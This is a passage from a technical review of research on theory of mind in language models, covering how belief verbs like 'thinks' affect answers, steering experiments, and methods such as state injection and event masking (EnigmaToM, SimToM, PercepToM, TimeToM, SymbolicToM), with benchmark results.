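The models could report a belief but tended to judge whether the claim was true instead. In 43% of a sample of their written reasoning, they mainly checked whether X was true. On false claims, they answered correctly 25% of the time when they did this and 76% when they did not. Telling them not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

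This error is nearly the opposite of the one in the wine story, where "thinks" leads a model to attribute a false belief to someone who knows the truth. Here, a model denies that someone holds a false belief they have just stated. A simple association between belief words and mistakes cannot explain both errors, so the effect of a word like "think" must depend on the type of text and question around it.

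### When these patterns appear in training

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested 50 checkpoints, or versions saved during pretraining, of each OLMo 2 model. They counted an answer as correct only if the model was right with both wordings. By this measure, the smaller models ended up doing better when the character saw the move, and the larger ones when the character missed it. This difference developed during pretraining, so it cannot have originated in instruction tuning.

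The passages resemble the Sally-Anne test, and general text contains many descriptions of it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models learned both the test's usual answer and an association with "thinks". Either could lead a model to name the old location.

Rivière and colleagues followed three OLMo 2 models and several Pythia models through pretraining in a study from June 2026. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, two sudden changes coincided near the end:

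- Accuracy rose above chance when the character missed the move and the passage used "goes to get".
- Accuracy fell below chance when the character saw the move and the passage used "thinks".

Both changes mean the model chose the original location more often, so some of the apparent progress on false beliefs may reflect a general shift towards that location rather than a better understanding of who knew what. The shift cannot explain all of the progress, because the model still answered 90% of the true-belief passages correctly with "goes to get".

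### Following the events of a story

A model presumably has to follow the events of a story before it can work out what the characters believe about them. To test this, Rivière and colleagues replaced the last sentence with factual ones such as "At the end of the story, the wine was in the" and "The person who moved the wine to the fridge was". The 13-billion-parameter model learned to complete these before it learned to handle false beliefs, and it generally did better on them. This order is consistent with belief tracking depending on event tracking, but the model may simply have learned the easier questions first.

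The model misidentified who first put the object away, and it also made mistakes about the character who moved it. Marta moves the wine to the fridge herself, so she must know it is there. Yet after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model favoured the garage, the wine's original location. Using "thinks" instead of the indirect wording multiplied the odds of the original location by about nine.

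Whether David had seen the move also affected the model's answer about Marta, by a factor of about 2.5. The model was more likely to attribute an outdated belief to Marta when David had one. It had apparently detected that someone in the story was mistaken but had not firmly linked the mistake to David. A correct answer about David is therefore weaker evidence of belief tracking than it appears, and asking about both characters is a better test.

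### Steering one internal direction

Kouwenhoven and colleagues then tried to produce the effect of "thinks" without changing the text. They used the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters, whose answers differed greatly between the two wordings. The method, called steering, has three steps:

1. Run the model on pairs of passages that differ only in whether the last sentence says "thinks" or "goes to get".
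2. At a chosen layer, subtract the model's internal numbers for the second passage from those for the first, then combine the differences into one list, which they call a think vector.
3. Add the vector to the model's internal numbers as it reads a new passage, or subtract it, and see how the answer changes.

The vector for each scenario came only from the other 11 scenarios, so it could not carry over details such as the wine or the fridge. Steering worked best at layers 10 to 12.

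| Passage | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the move, "goes to get" | accuracy rose | accuracy fell |
| Missed the move, "thinks" | accuracy fell | accuracy fell |
| Saw the move, "goes to get" | accuracy fell | accuracy rose |
| Saw the move, "thinks" | little change | accuracy rose |

Most of these changes match what adding or removing "thinks" would do. The exception is that the model did worse when the researchers added the vector to false-belief passages that already contained the word. The model was already nearly perfect on those passages without the vector, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that adding the word's effect a second time disrupted it.

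The experiment shows that this internal difference can change the model's answers, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. It does not show that the vector represents thinking, because the vector captures every difference between the two final sentences. They also differ in other words, such as "is in the" and "from the", and in whether they describe an action. Kouwenhoven and colleagues recommend testing other verbs, such as "believes" or "assumes", which would help to separate these differences.

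The vector also differs from a record of what a character believes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 experiment in which Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two models with 7 billion parameters. The results suggest that the models represented a character's belief separately from the reader's. A model might therefore correctly represent that David knows where the wine is, while "thinks" has more influence on the word it predicts. Nobody has tested this by measuring both in the same model.

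### Instruction tuning and reasoning training

Training after pretraining changed the crossover but did not remove it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that instruction tuning made the models somewhat better at false beliefs in passages with "goes to get", which reduced the difference between the wordings. Rivière and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model also improved markedly on these passages, but its poor results on true beliefs with "thinks" did not change.

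Further training for reasoning strengthened the crossover. It helped mainly with false beliefs after "thinks". For false beliefs after "goes to get", the odds of a correct answer were only about a third of those expected from the overall benefit of reasoning training. The models also did worse on true beliefs. These estimates are imprecise because only a few of the models had reasoning training.

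The models also had to choose a location without first writing out any reasoning, so the results do not show how well they do when used as intended. However, o1-preview, which does reason first, showed the same imbalance on the reworded ToMi stories.

### What the training text explains

The effect of "thinks" is better evidence than the original argument about reporting bias that training text shapes answers about beliefs, because researchers watched the effect develop as the models learned from text. But it suggests that the models misapply something they learned from text, whereas the original argument was that they lack an inference that text leaves out.

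None of these studies changed the training text. Comparing checkpoints shows how a model's behavior changes with more training text, but not which sentences caused the change. Comparing model families does not isolate the cause either, because OLMo 2 and Pythia differ in design and in the amount and content of their training text.

Training a model on data with certain sentences removed could identify the cause. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) calls this filtered corpus training, and *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) used it to study a rare construction. In one version, the researchers removed all 2,312 sentences containing "let alone" or similar phrases such as "much less".

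The simplest filter for beliefs would remove every sentence with "thinks". A more precise one would remove only the cases in which the belief turns out to be false, but someone would have to judge each case from the surrounding text. If the crossover disappeared but the model still distinguished a character who saw the move from one who missed it, the crossover and that ability would have separate sources in the training text. If both disappeared, models might learn to track beliefs partly from sentences about what people think.

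This experiment would not answer the question if it used only small models, and the same is true of adding omitted facts to the training text. The filtered and unfiltered models would both need to be large enough, and train on enough text, for the crossover to appear.

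## Writing out the states a story omits

It is easier to fill in missing facts when a model reads a story than to add them to its training text. State injection adds generated entity states to the story before the model answers. Correct states can raise scores considerably, but one generator built for this purpose got only 70–86% of them right, depending on its size and the type of text. Also, a list of locations doesn't show which characters saw something move.

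### The procedure

State injection has three steps:

1. Choose the entities and attributes that matter for the question, such as the milk's location.
2. Work out the value of each attribute after every event.
3. Write the new values into the story after the event that produced them.

Here is the milk story with the states written in by hand:

| Event | Added states |
|---|---|
| Sally and Anne are in the kitchen. | Sally's location is the kitchen. Anne's location is the kitchen. |
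| The milk is in the fridge. | The milk's location is the fridge. The fridge's location is the kitchen. |
| Sally takes the rubbish out. | Sally's location is outside the kitchen. |
| Anne moves the milk to the cupboard. | The milk's location is the cupboard. The cupboard's location is the kitchen. The fridge no longer contains the milk. |

The third row matters most because the original text never places Sally outside the kitchen. If a generator leaves out her departure, the story becomes longer but no more helpful.

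Even the full version leaves the model to infer that Sally cannot see the cupboard from where she is and that nobody tells her about the move. A generator could add those facts too. It could even add that Sally still believes the milk is in the fridge, but that would answer the question for the model.

### How EnigmaToM generates the states

Xu and colleagues' method, EnigmaToM, gets its states from a "neural knowledge base", a language model trained to supply facts in a fixed format. They built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on OpenPI2.0, a dataset of 25,600 state changes that people identified in how-to articles from WikiHow.

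The format comes from the original OpenPI dataset. *A Dataset for Tracking Entities in Open Domain Procedural Text* (2020) describes each change with a sentence like "attribute of entity was X before and Y afterwards". OpenPI2.0 groups different names for the same entity and rates how important each entity is. Xu and colleagues shortened OpenPI's sentence to "attribute of entity becomes Y", so that the generator only has to predict the new value.

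How-to articles are an imperfect source for stories about beliefs. *OpenPI-C* (2023) reports quality problems in the original annotations, which people then corrected, and notes that the data covers only everyday scenarios in English. Instructions also usually describe one person doing everything, so they probably include few people who know different things.

EnigmaToM queries the generator in two steps. First, a language model reads the whole story and the questions, and lists at most five entities with the attributes that matter. The generator then goes through the events in order. For each one, it reads the story up to that point and gives the current state of every attribute on the list. In simplified notation, where + means joining pieces of text, the enriched story is:

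enriched story = e₁ + s₁ + e₂ + s₂ + … + eₙ + sₙ

Here eᵢ is the *i*-th event, and sᵢ contains the states after it, except for the characters' locations.

In the ToMi story about the t-shirt, for example, EnigmaToM adds three states to the event "Emily moved the t-shirt to the basket": the t-shirt is in the basket, the basket contains the t-shirt, and the cupboard is empty. It adds none to "Benjamin hates the coat". The generator also infers that Abigail is outside the crawlspace after she exits, but EnigmaToM uses characters' locations for masking instead of adding them to the text.

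In the milk story, injection alone would therefore leave out the most useful state, that Sally is outside, but still add that the milk is in the cupboard and no longer in the fridge. A model that tends to name the latest location might then be even more likely to answer "the cupboard", although this is a guess.

EnigmaToM can also use a prompted general language model instead of the fine-tuned generator. The prompt tells the model to assume that characters stay where they are unless an event states that they left. A model that followed this rule strictly would assume Sally was still in the kitchen, so the prompt would need changing for stories as sparse as this one.

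### How accurate the states are

Xu and colleagues checked both steps by hand. For choosing entities and attributes, they report two measures. Precision is the share of the chosen items that are needed, and recall is the share of the needed items that the model chose. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Llama 3.3 70B had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.97 on ToMi, for an F1 score of 0.91. On FANToM, its precision was 0.88, its recall 0.97 and its F1 score 0.92. The model rarely missed something important but sometimes included things the question did not require.

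The states themselves were less reliable. Three graduate students each labelled 100 states, marking a state as accurate if it followed from the text. If Abigail moves a pumpkin to the bathtub, "the location of the pumpkin is in the bathtub" is accurate, but "the location of Abigail is in the bathtub" is not, because she can put it there without climbing in. The table compares the original generator with a larger one based on Llama 3.3 70B.

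| Generator | Accuracy on ToMi | Tokens per state on ToMi | Accuracy on FANToM | Tokens per state on FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 81% | 8 | 77% | 9 |
| 70 billion parameters | 86% | 10 | 70% | 31 |

With so few labelled states, some of the difference between the generators could be due to chance. But even at the highest accuracy, many stories have at least one error. If an answer depended on five states, each with an independent 86% chance of being right, all five would be right only 47% of the time. With a 70% chance for each state, all five would be right 17% of the time.

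A model can answer a question about a story correctly even when it has a character's beliefs wrong. *OmniToM* (2026) gives an example in which a model answers correctly and accurately records what Bob believes about a ball, but misrepresents what Bob thinks Alice believes. The benchmark therefore has models write out each character's beliefs so that researchers can check them separately.

### When longer states help

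On ToMi, the larger generator's extra words often made a state more useful. For example, after Amelia moved a belt to the pantry, the larger generator wrote that she knew the belt was in the pantry, while the smaller one wrote only that her knowledge of the belt's location "is known".

On FANToM, the extra words often contained invented details. In one conversation, Breanna says she had a long-distance relationship for a few months and it did not work out. The larger generator added that she had been exposed to Nickolas and Raelynn's methods, including trust, commitment and regular calls, though her remark mentions none of this. Such additions are particularly risky in a test of who knows what, because they can give a character knowledge that the text does not support.

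These differences carried over to the final answers. Xu and colleagues tested seven answering models with each generator:

- **ToMi:** the larger generator raised every model's score, by 1 to 8 points.
- **FANToM:** it lowered every model's score, by 1 to 8 points.
- **HiToM:** it raised GPT-4o's score by 11 points but changed the others by less than 4, and three of them fell slightly.

These scores come from the full method, including masking, so a wrong location could also have led it to hide the wrong event.

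Xu and colleagues attribute the drop on FANToM to invented details and the loss of a short, useful summary. Their results do not separate these two causes, because a long state can distract a model even if every word is true. Limiting the larger generator to about ten tokens per state would help show which matters more.

With all seven answering models, the prompted generator did better than the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter one on HiToM and worse on FANToM. A generator that works well on lists of events may therefore be a poor choice for conversations.

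### Asking for the state after each part

Discrete World Models, which Huang, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models*, introduced, needs no separate generator. It divides the story into parts and, after each one, asks the answering model to describe the current situation and what each character believes. With T parts, the final prompt is:

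x + (p₁ + w + a₁) + (p₂ + w + a₂) + … + (p_T + w + a_T) + y

Here x is a general instruction, p is a part of the story, w is the request for a description, a is the model's description, and y is the final question. The model's input for each new description includes its earlier ones. Unlike EnigmaToM, the method has the model describe beliefs as well as physical states, and it does not first select the entities that matter for the question.

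In one ToMi story, Isabella moves pyjamas from a bottle to a drawer while Benjamin is in the room. Both then leave, and Benjamin returns. The question is where he thinks Isabella will look for the pyjamas. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 incorrectly wrote that Benjamin had left before the move and answered "the bottle". With Discrete World Models, it wrote that he knew about the move and answered "the drawer".

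The method's best score on FANToM was 58%, compared with 40% for step-by-step reasoning. The two approaches scored almost the same on ToMi (62.5% and 62.9%), and the method did slightly worse on the very short stories in SocialIQa. Some of these scores may reflect memorised text. A related model, GPT-3.5-Instruct, could continue 52% of sampled ToMi items and 35% of sampled FANToM items word for word. Huang and colleagues found no clear evidence that memorisation affected the comparison.

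They also counted how many times the thing a question asks about changes during the story. The best number of parts was close to this count on all five benchmarks. On ToMi, for example, the average was 2.6 changes and three parts worked best. When they let a model choose where to divide the story, it did so after every sentence, and its descriptions became noisier and less accurate. As with EnigmaToM's longer states, writing more gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

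Choosing what to track matters so much in conversations because, by the same counts, an average FANToM question depends on about 2.4 changes, while the conversation contains about 59 others that are irrelevant to it.

### Including what each character observed

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Models*, also cite reporting bias as a reason to write out missing information. Their method, S³AP, has a language model turn a story into a series of time steps without seeing the question. Each step lists the state of the surroundings and what each character observes, does and thinks. The model that answers the question receives these steps along with the original story.

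Seven answering models gained an average of 11 points on FANToM's strict score and 5 points on ToMi when given lists written by OpenAI's o3. The average gain on HiToM was 2 points, which could be due to chance. The format of the list made little difference. On 100 reworded ToMi questions, GPT-4o scored 85% without the list, 89% with it as bullet points and 88% with it as structured data.

A model that is worse at answering can still write useful lists of states. On the reworded ToMi stories, o3-mini scored lower than o1 when each answered directly, but its lists raised o1's score from 83.5% to 94.3%, a larger gain than o1 got from its own lists. The gain also depends on the answering model. With lists from o3, Qwen3 models with 32 or 80 billion parameters gained 13 or 14 points, while two much smaller ones gained only 1 or 2.

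Errors in the list often led to wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues examined 64 questions that o1 got wrong when using lists it had written. They traced 80% of the failures to misreading the story and only 8% to reasoning alone.

These gains do not come only from tracking the physical world. If a list includes what a character observed, the model no longer has to work that out from the story, and if it includes what the character thinks, it may contain the answer.

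### Whether tracking the world is the hard part

If models mainly struggle to keep track of events, they should also fail questions that do not depend on who knows what. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explore Theory-of-Mind* with ExploreToM, a program that builds stories from actions such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact. Each action updates the program's record of the world and of everyone's beliefs, and this record supplies the correct answers. The program then searches for stories that are difficult for a given model.

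Some of its questions have the same answer for every character. If everyone can see Anne, for example, everyone will agree on where she is. Answering these questions requires only state tracking, but models did worse on them than on questions whose answers depend on the character.

| | Answer depends on the character | Everyone would give the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 31% |
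| Mixtral 8x7B | 45% | 26% |

This shows that the models had serious trouble with state tracking, but not that state tracking is generally harder than belief tracking, because the search selected stories in which the models made mistakes. The two groups may also contain different proportions of yes-or-no questions, which are easier to guess.

Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, compare the two abilities more directly by asking different questions about the same event. Their program, StorySim, writes stories in which characters move between rooms. Suppose Bob and Charlie are both with Alice when she leaves for another room. The program can then ask:

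- **A belief question:** Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?
- **A tracking question:** When Bob and Charlie were in the same room as Alice, where did she go?
- **A tracking question about objects:** the same question about a story in which someone moves three objects between rooms.

All three questions have the same answer. The 2026 version of the study gave each model 100 stories of 100 events. GPT-4, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the Qwen 3.5 models all did much worse on the belief question than on the tracking questions. GPT-5.4 scored only 9 points higher than GPT-4 on beliefs, despite being about two years newer. Most models tracked people and objects equally well.

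To compare answers story by story, Getachew and Saparov define:

theory-of-mind advantage = (stories with only the belief question right) − (stories with only the tracking question right)

The result was negative for every model. The paper concludes that tracking sets an upper limit on how well models answer belief questions. This cannot be a strict limit for each story, because GPT-5.4 got 19 tracking questions wrong but answered the matching belief question correctly in 10 of those stories.

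The tracking question also helps the model by mentioning the moment when all three characters were together, whereas the belief question leaves the model to find that moment and work out why it matters. The gap between the two questions therefore reflects how hard it is both to find the relevant event and to reason about a nested belief. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with ExploreToM's. Models can struggle to track a difficult story and still do worse on a belief question than on a matching tracking question that identifies the relevant event.

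Writing out every event doesn't reliably solve the problem. DeepSeek-R1 often tried to list all the characters' movements in these long stories. In one case, it wrote that the story contained mistakes, went back over earlier events and ran out of space before answering.

### Training on state tracking

A model could instead learn to track states better through training. Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 79,700 questions and answers about ExploreToM stories.

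| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| HiToM | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The training helped most on benchmarks whose stories resembled the training examples. Sclar and colleagues suggest that performance on FANToM did not improve because its conversations can exceed 1,000 tokens, while the training examples had at most 300.

Practice at state tracking alone was not enough. In another experiment, five versions of the model were trained on different proportions of stories that require theory of mind. The ToMi score depended heavily on having many of these stories in the training data, even though some questions about them needed only state tracking.

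Stories in which characters' beliefs differ are uncommon unless someone deliberately writes them. When the program combined actions at random, characters had no relevant differences in belief in at least 78% of the stories. Sclar and colleagues suspect that ordinary training text has a similar imbalance. This imbalance differs from reporting bias, because a story could state every fact and still give a model no practice with false beliefs if every character sees everything.

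They also had a language model turn the bare lists of actions into natural stories. Llama 3.1 70B scored about 12 points higher on the stories than on the lists, partly because the added text sometimes made characters' mental states explicit. Filling in a story can therefore make questions about it easier without improving how well a model tracks the world.

### Letting a program update the states

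The methods that write states at the time of answering rely on a language model to work out every change. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, give part of this job to an ordinary program. Their method, PDDL-Mind, has four steps:

1. A language model translates the opening situation into a formal description.
2. It translates the story into a sequence of seven possible actions: move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell.
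3. A program checks whether each action is possible and, if so, updates the state. It ignores impossible actions.
4. The language model answers the question using the resulting list of states.

The rules for each action are written in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for what an action requires and changes. The table shows GPT-4o's scores on two benchmarks about people acting in households.

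| Method | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| Discrete World Models | 36.0% | 63.2% |
| PDDL-Mind, actions only | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| PDDL-Mind, with checked states | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| People | 82.5% | 93.5% |

Translating the story into actions accounts for much of the improvement. Adding the checked states raised the scores by another 9 to 11 points without extra calls to a language model. When GPT-4o wrote its own rules for the actions, it did slightly worse than with the actions alone.

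Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mainly test whether a model can read a story correctly and track its states, not whether it can reason about beliefs. But the program also records which objects each character has seen and which remarks each has heard, so the gain comes partly from help with perspective-taking. The experiment does not separate this from help with physical states.

Some difficulty with reasoning remained. Of 40 wrong answers examined, 13 came from an incorrect or incomplete list of states and 27 from poor reasoning about a correct one. In one of those 27, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there. GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for chips, although leaving them suggests she wanted something else.

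The program can reject an impossible action, but it cannot detect when one is missing. For example, a language model might translate "Sally takes the rubbish out" as grabbing and dropping a bag, without moving to another place. The program would accept both actions and keep Sally in the kitchen while Anne moves the milk. The answer would still be "the cupboard", even though every state followed from the rules.

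## Hiding the events a character did not perceive

Before the model answers, masking removes the story events that a character did not perceive. When it removes the right events, even models that usually fail false-belief questions answer nearly all of them correctly. The hard part is deciding which events to remove. Most methods assume that people perceive whatever happens where they are, which fails when someone looks through a window or gets a phone call. The methods that handle nested beliefs also keep the same events for "Anne thinks that Sally thinks" as for "Sally thinks that Anne thinks", although the answers can differ.

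### How deleting an event changes the question

In the milk story, masking for Sally removes one sentence:

> Sally and Anne are in the kitchen. The milk is in the fridge. Sally takes the rubbish out. Where will Sally look for the milk?

The text now gives only one location for the milk. The model can answer by finding that location, without working out what Sally knows. Even a model that always names the latest location will answer "the fridge".

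*Perceptions to Beliefs* explains that hiding the events a character did not perceive turns a false-belief story into a true-belief one. The model and the character then have the same information, so the model can answer as if the story were simply true. The method assumes that characters believe what they perceive.

Which events should be hidden depends on the question. Answering "Where is the milk really?" requires the whole story, because without the last sentence the model would wrongly answer "the fridge". Masking also requires working out that Sally missed the move, which the story leaves the reader to infer. A correct answer after masking is therefore weak evidence about the answering model's theory of mind, unless that model chose which events to hide.

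### Asking the model what the character knows

Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, let the model choose. Their method, SimToM, draws on simulation theory, the view that people understand others by first imagining themselves in the other person's place. It uses two prompts:

1. The first gives the model the story and asks which events the character knows about.
2. The second gives the model only those events and asks the question.

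In one example, a woman fills a cup with steamed whole milk, and a man swaps the milk for oat milk without her seeing. She then adds cinnamon. When asked what she believes the customer got, a model given the full story often answers oat milk with cinnamon. If the first prompt removes the swap from the story, the only milk left in it is whole milk.

The table shows the original results on ToMi's false-belief questions. Guessing would score 50%, but the models could also decline to answer.

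| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25.5% | 74.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.3% | 34.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 39.3% | 16.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 40.0% |

GPT-3.5 scored 81% when one prompt asked it to list the events and a second asked it to answer. Its score fell to 59% when a single prompt asked for both, and to 32% when the first of the two prompts asked for general reasoning instead of a list of events.

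Wilf and colleagues also had four people choose the events without seeing the questions. With their lists, GPT-3.5 scored 96%, so most of its remaining errors had come from choosing the wrong events. Giving the model three worked examples of choosing events raised its score to only 85.5%.

According to *Perceptions to Beliefs*, SimToM's prompts for ToMi include hints about which events a character should know about, so the model had some help choosing. These hints would need rewriting for other kinds of story.

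### Labelling who perceived each event

*Perceptions to Beliefs* introduced PercepToM, which divides the work between a model and a simple program:

1. The model lists who perceived each sentence of the story.
2. The program keeps only the sentences with the character's name on the list.
3. The model answers the question from those sentences.

In one story, Ella and Lucas are in a cellar with some boots in a cupboard. Lucas leaves, and Ella moves the boots to a pantry. The model lists only Ella as perceiving the move, so the program removes the sentence describing it before the model predicts where Lucas will look for the boots.

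The paper also tested whether models have more trouble inferring what people perceive or what they believe as a result. On average, eight models correctly listed who perceived what for 78% of the sentences in ToMi and 93% of the remarks in FANToM. They did much worse at inferring beliefs, even when the prompt included correct lists. The table shows results for ToMi's false-belief stories.

| Model | Sentences with the right people listed | Belief question, story only | Belief question, correct lists added | Belief question, correct lists used for masking |
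|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 95% | 78% | 72% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 90% | 86% | 99% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 89% | 28% | 38% | 99% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72% | 80% | 32% | 98% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 92% | 60% | 61% | 97% |

The last two columns use the same information about who perceived what. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 38% when it had to ignore the unseen events itself and 99% when the program deleted them. The paper concludes that models lack what psychologists call inhibitory control, the ability to suppress irrelevant information. But some of the gain may have come from the format, because the prompt with the lists used a data format and the masked story used ordinary sentences.

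With the models' own lists, PercepToM raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on these stories from 78% to 100%. On FANToM's false-belief conversations, it raised GPT-4o's strict score from 1.7 to 56.6.

Even with correct lists, masking lowered GPT-4o's score on ToMi's true-belief questions from 85% to 66%. GPT-4o scored 100% on them with SymbolicToM, which also rewrites "Where will Bob look for the celery?" as "Where is the celery?". The paper suggests that this rewording explains SymbolicToM's advantage. If so, deleting events is not enough, because a question that still mentions someone's belief can lead a model to answer as if that belief were false.

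The good results in listing who perceived what also depend on the instructions. The ToMi prompt includes the rule that characters perceive everything in their location and nothing elsewhere, so the model mainly has to track who is where.

### Comparing the times when characters were present

SimToM takes only one character's perspective, which leaves part of a second-order question unsolved. Its program for ToMi takes the third word of the question as the character's name. In "Where does Benjamin think that Abigail searches for the t-shirt?", that word is "Benjamin", so the model still has to work out what Benjamin thinks Abigail knows. This may be why SimToM raised GPT-4's accuracy by 43 points on first-order questions but only 10 on second-order ones, according to figures in *TIMETOM* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

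Hou and colleagues' method, TimeToM, gives each sentence a time and then has the model list the events each character knows about. For a first-order question, the model shortens the list to the states of objects and answers from that. For a nested question, it first answers from the full list. A tool then finds the times when all the characters named in the question were aware of events, and the model reconsiders its answer using only the events from those times.

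In one story, John is present from time 1 to time 7. Alice leaves at time 3 and returns at time 6, and Bob leaves at time 5. Some celery is in a basket at time 2, in a box at time 4 and on a table at time 7.

- **Where does John think Bob will look?** John and Bob share times 1 to 5, so the answer is the box.
- **Where does John think Bob thinks Alice will look?** All three share only times 1 to 3, so the answer is the basket.

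TimeToM raised GPT-4's score on ToMi's second-order questions from 65.5% to 94.5%. GPT-4 scored 79% with the lists of events alone and about 95% after reconsidering with the shared times, so just over half of the gain depended on those times. On FANToM, TimeToM raised GPT-4's strict score from 8.7 to 41.7.

Having the model reconsider its first answer also lets it reject incorrect shared times. GPT-3.5 made more mistakes in its lists, so the shared times were less reliable. It scored 69% when it used them directly and 72% when it weighed them against its first answer.

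### Keeping a graph of each character's beliefs

SymbolicToM, from Sclar and colleagues, builds a graph of the world in which the points are characters, objects, containers and rooms, and the links are facts such as "the milk is in the fridge". It also keeps a graph for each character's beliefs and for each nested belief. It updates them after every sentence:

1. A small language model finds existing facts that the sentence contradicts.
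2. Another language model states the result of the event, such as "the milk is in the cupboard", and the program adds this fact to the graph.
3. The program counts every character connected to the new fact as a witness. Anne is a witness because she and the cupboard are both linked to the kitchen.
4. It deletes the outdated facts from the graph of the world, then makes the same changes to the witnesses' belief graphs.

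The program updates a nested graph only if every character in it witnesses the event. To answer a question, the program selects the matching graph and collects the story sentences its facts came from. The language model then reads only those sentences and answers the simplified question.

In 2023, SymbolicToM raised GPT-3's average score on ToMi by 38 points to 92%. It also worked on three types of story with different plots. GPT-4 scored 100% on each with SymbolicToM, compared with 58%, 62% and 97% without it. A version of GPT-3 trained on ToMi scored 98.5% on the original benchmark but only 51%, 68% and 32% on the new types.

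Rewording the sentences, with phrases such as "tiptoed from the room" and "emerged from the room", caused more errors in the graphs, although the method still helped considerably. All 19 wordings for a departure named the room the person left, so none was as sparse as "Sally takes the rubbish out".

### Iterative masking with locations

Xu and colleagues' EnigmaToM hides events from a character by using the locations that its state generator produces after each event. A program builds a graph that links every event to the place where it happens. It then makes a similar graph for each character, leaving the location empty for events the character could not observe. The program uses these character graphs as masks, removing any event with an empty location.

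For nested beliefs, EnigmaToM applies one mask after another. Xu and colleagues call this iterative masking. In simplified notation:

masked story = G ⊗ G(c₁) ⊗ G(c₂) ⊗ … ⊗ G(c_k)

Here G is the graph of all events, G(c₁) is the graph of the first character named in the question, k is the belief order, and ⊗ means applying a mask. A language model also shortens the question, so "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the milk is?" becomes "Where does Sally think the milk is?"

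Suppose the milk story continues after Anne moves the milk. The table shows what happens to each event for the question "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the milk is?"

| Event | Anne perceives it | Sally perceives it | Left after both masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sally and Anne are in the kitchen. | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. The milk is in the fridge. | yes | yes | yes |
| 3. Sally takes the rubbish out. | yes | yes | yes |
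| 4. Anne moves the milk to the cupboard. | yes | no | no |
| 5. Anne goes upstairs. | yes | no | no |
| 6. Sally comes back and finds the milk in the cupboard. | no | yes | no |
| 7. Sally puts the milk on the table. | no | yes | no |

Anne's mask removes events 6 and 7, and Sally's removes events 4 and 5. Applying both leaves the first three events, which place the milk in the fridge. This is correct, because Anne does not know that Sally has come back and found the milk. Anne's mask alone would leave the cupboard as the latest location, which is where Anne believes the milk is, and Sally's alone would leave the table, which is where Sally believes it is.

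On HiToM, EnigmaToM with the prompted generator raised accuracy by an average of 16 points on third-order questions and 15 points on fourth-order ones, compared with asking the models directly.

### How many graphs each method needs

SymbolicToM keeps a separate graph for every possible sequence of characters. With m characters and beliefs up to order k, Xu and colleagues give the largest number of graphs as:

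m!/(m − 1)! + m!/(m − 2)! + … + m!/(m − k)!

With five characters and beliefs up to the fourth order, this is 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 = 205. EnigmaToM needs six graphs for any belief order, one of all events and one for each character.

The practical difference can be smaller. Sclar and colleagues point out that a program could read the questions first and build only the graphs it needs. Many of the 205 graphs are also duplicates. The graphs for "Anne, Sally" and "Sally, Anne" always match, because each changes only when both people witness an event. Five people form 5 + 10 + 10 + 5 = 30 groups of one to four, so 30 graphs would hold the same information.

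TimeToM needs only one list for each character, so the number of lists does not grow with belief order either. Counting graphs or lists also leaves out the work of filling them in. EnigmaToM still has to find every character's location throughout the story, and TimeToM has a model write every list.

### When a mask hides the wrong event

A mask is only as accurate as the information used to build it. If EnigmaToM's generator misses Sally's departure, her mask removes nothing. If the generator places her outside one event too early, the mask also removes the sentence about the fridge, leaving the model without a location for its answer.

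Xu and colleagues warn that such errors can accumulate in nested questions, because each additional character adds another mask. A wrongly deleted event is especially hard to recover from because it is missing from the answering model's input. If the model instead gets a wrong entity state alongside the original story, it can at least detect the conflict.

*PICTURE* (August 2026) argues that the output format can cause these mistakes. Methods that hide events usually require the model to give its selection in a fixed format, which can make models reason less well. In the paper's example, an existing method wrongly removes the second event of a story. *PICTURE* instead has the model explain in its own words what the character does not know.

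Explaining what Sally missed avoids deleting useful events, but the explanation is likely to mention the cupboard, which could distract the model. In the 2024 tests, models often failed to ignore events a character had not perceived, even when given correct lists of who perceived each event. A clear explanation may be easier for models to use than a list, and newer models may be less easily distracted.

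### When location is a poor guide to perception

People can perceive events in a room without being in it. *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) describes a story in which a boy called Murat puts some chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. His sister Ayla then moves it to a toy box, and Murat sees her do it as he passes the window. A mask based on which room each character is in would remove this event from Murat's version of the story, and the model would wrongly answer that he will look in the drawer.

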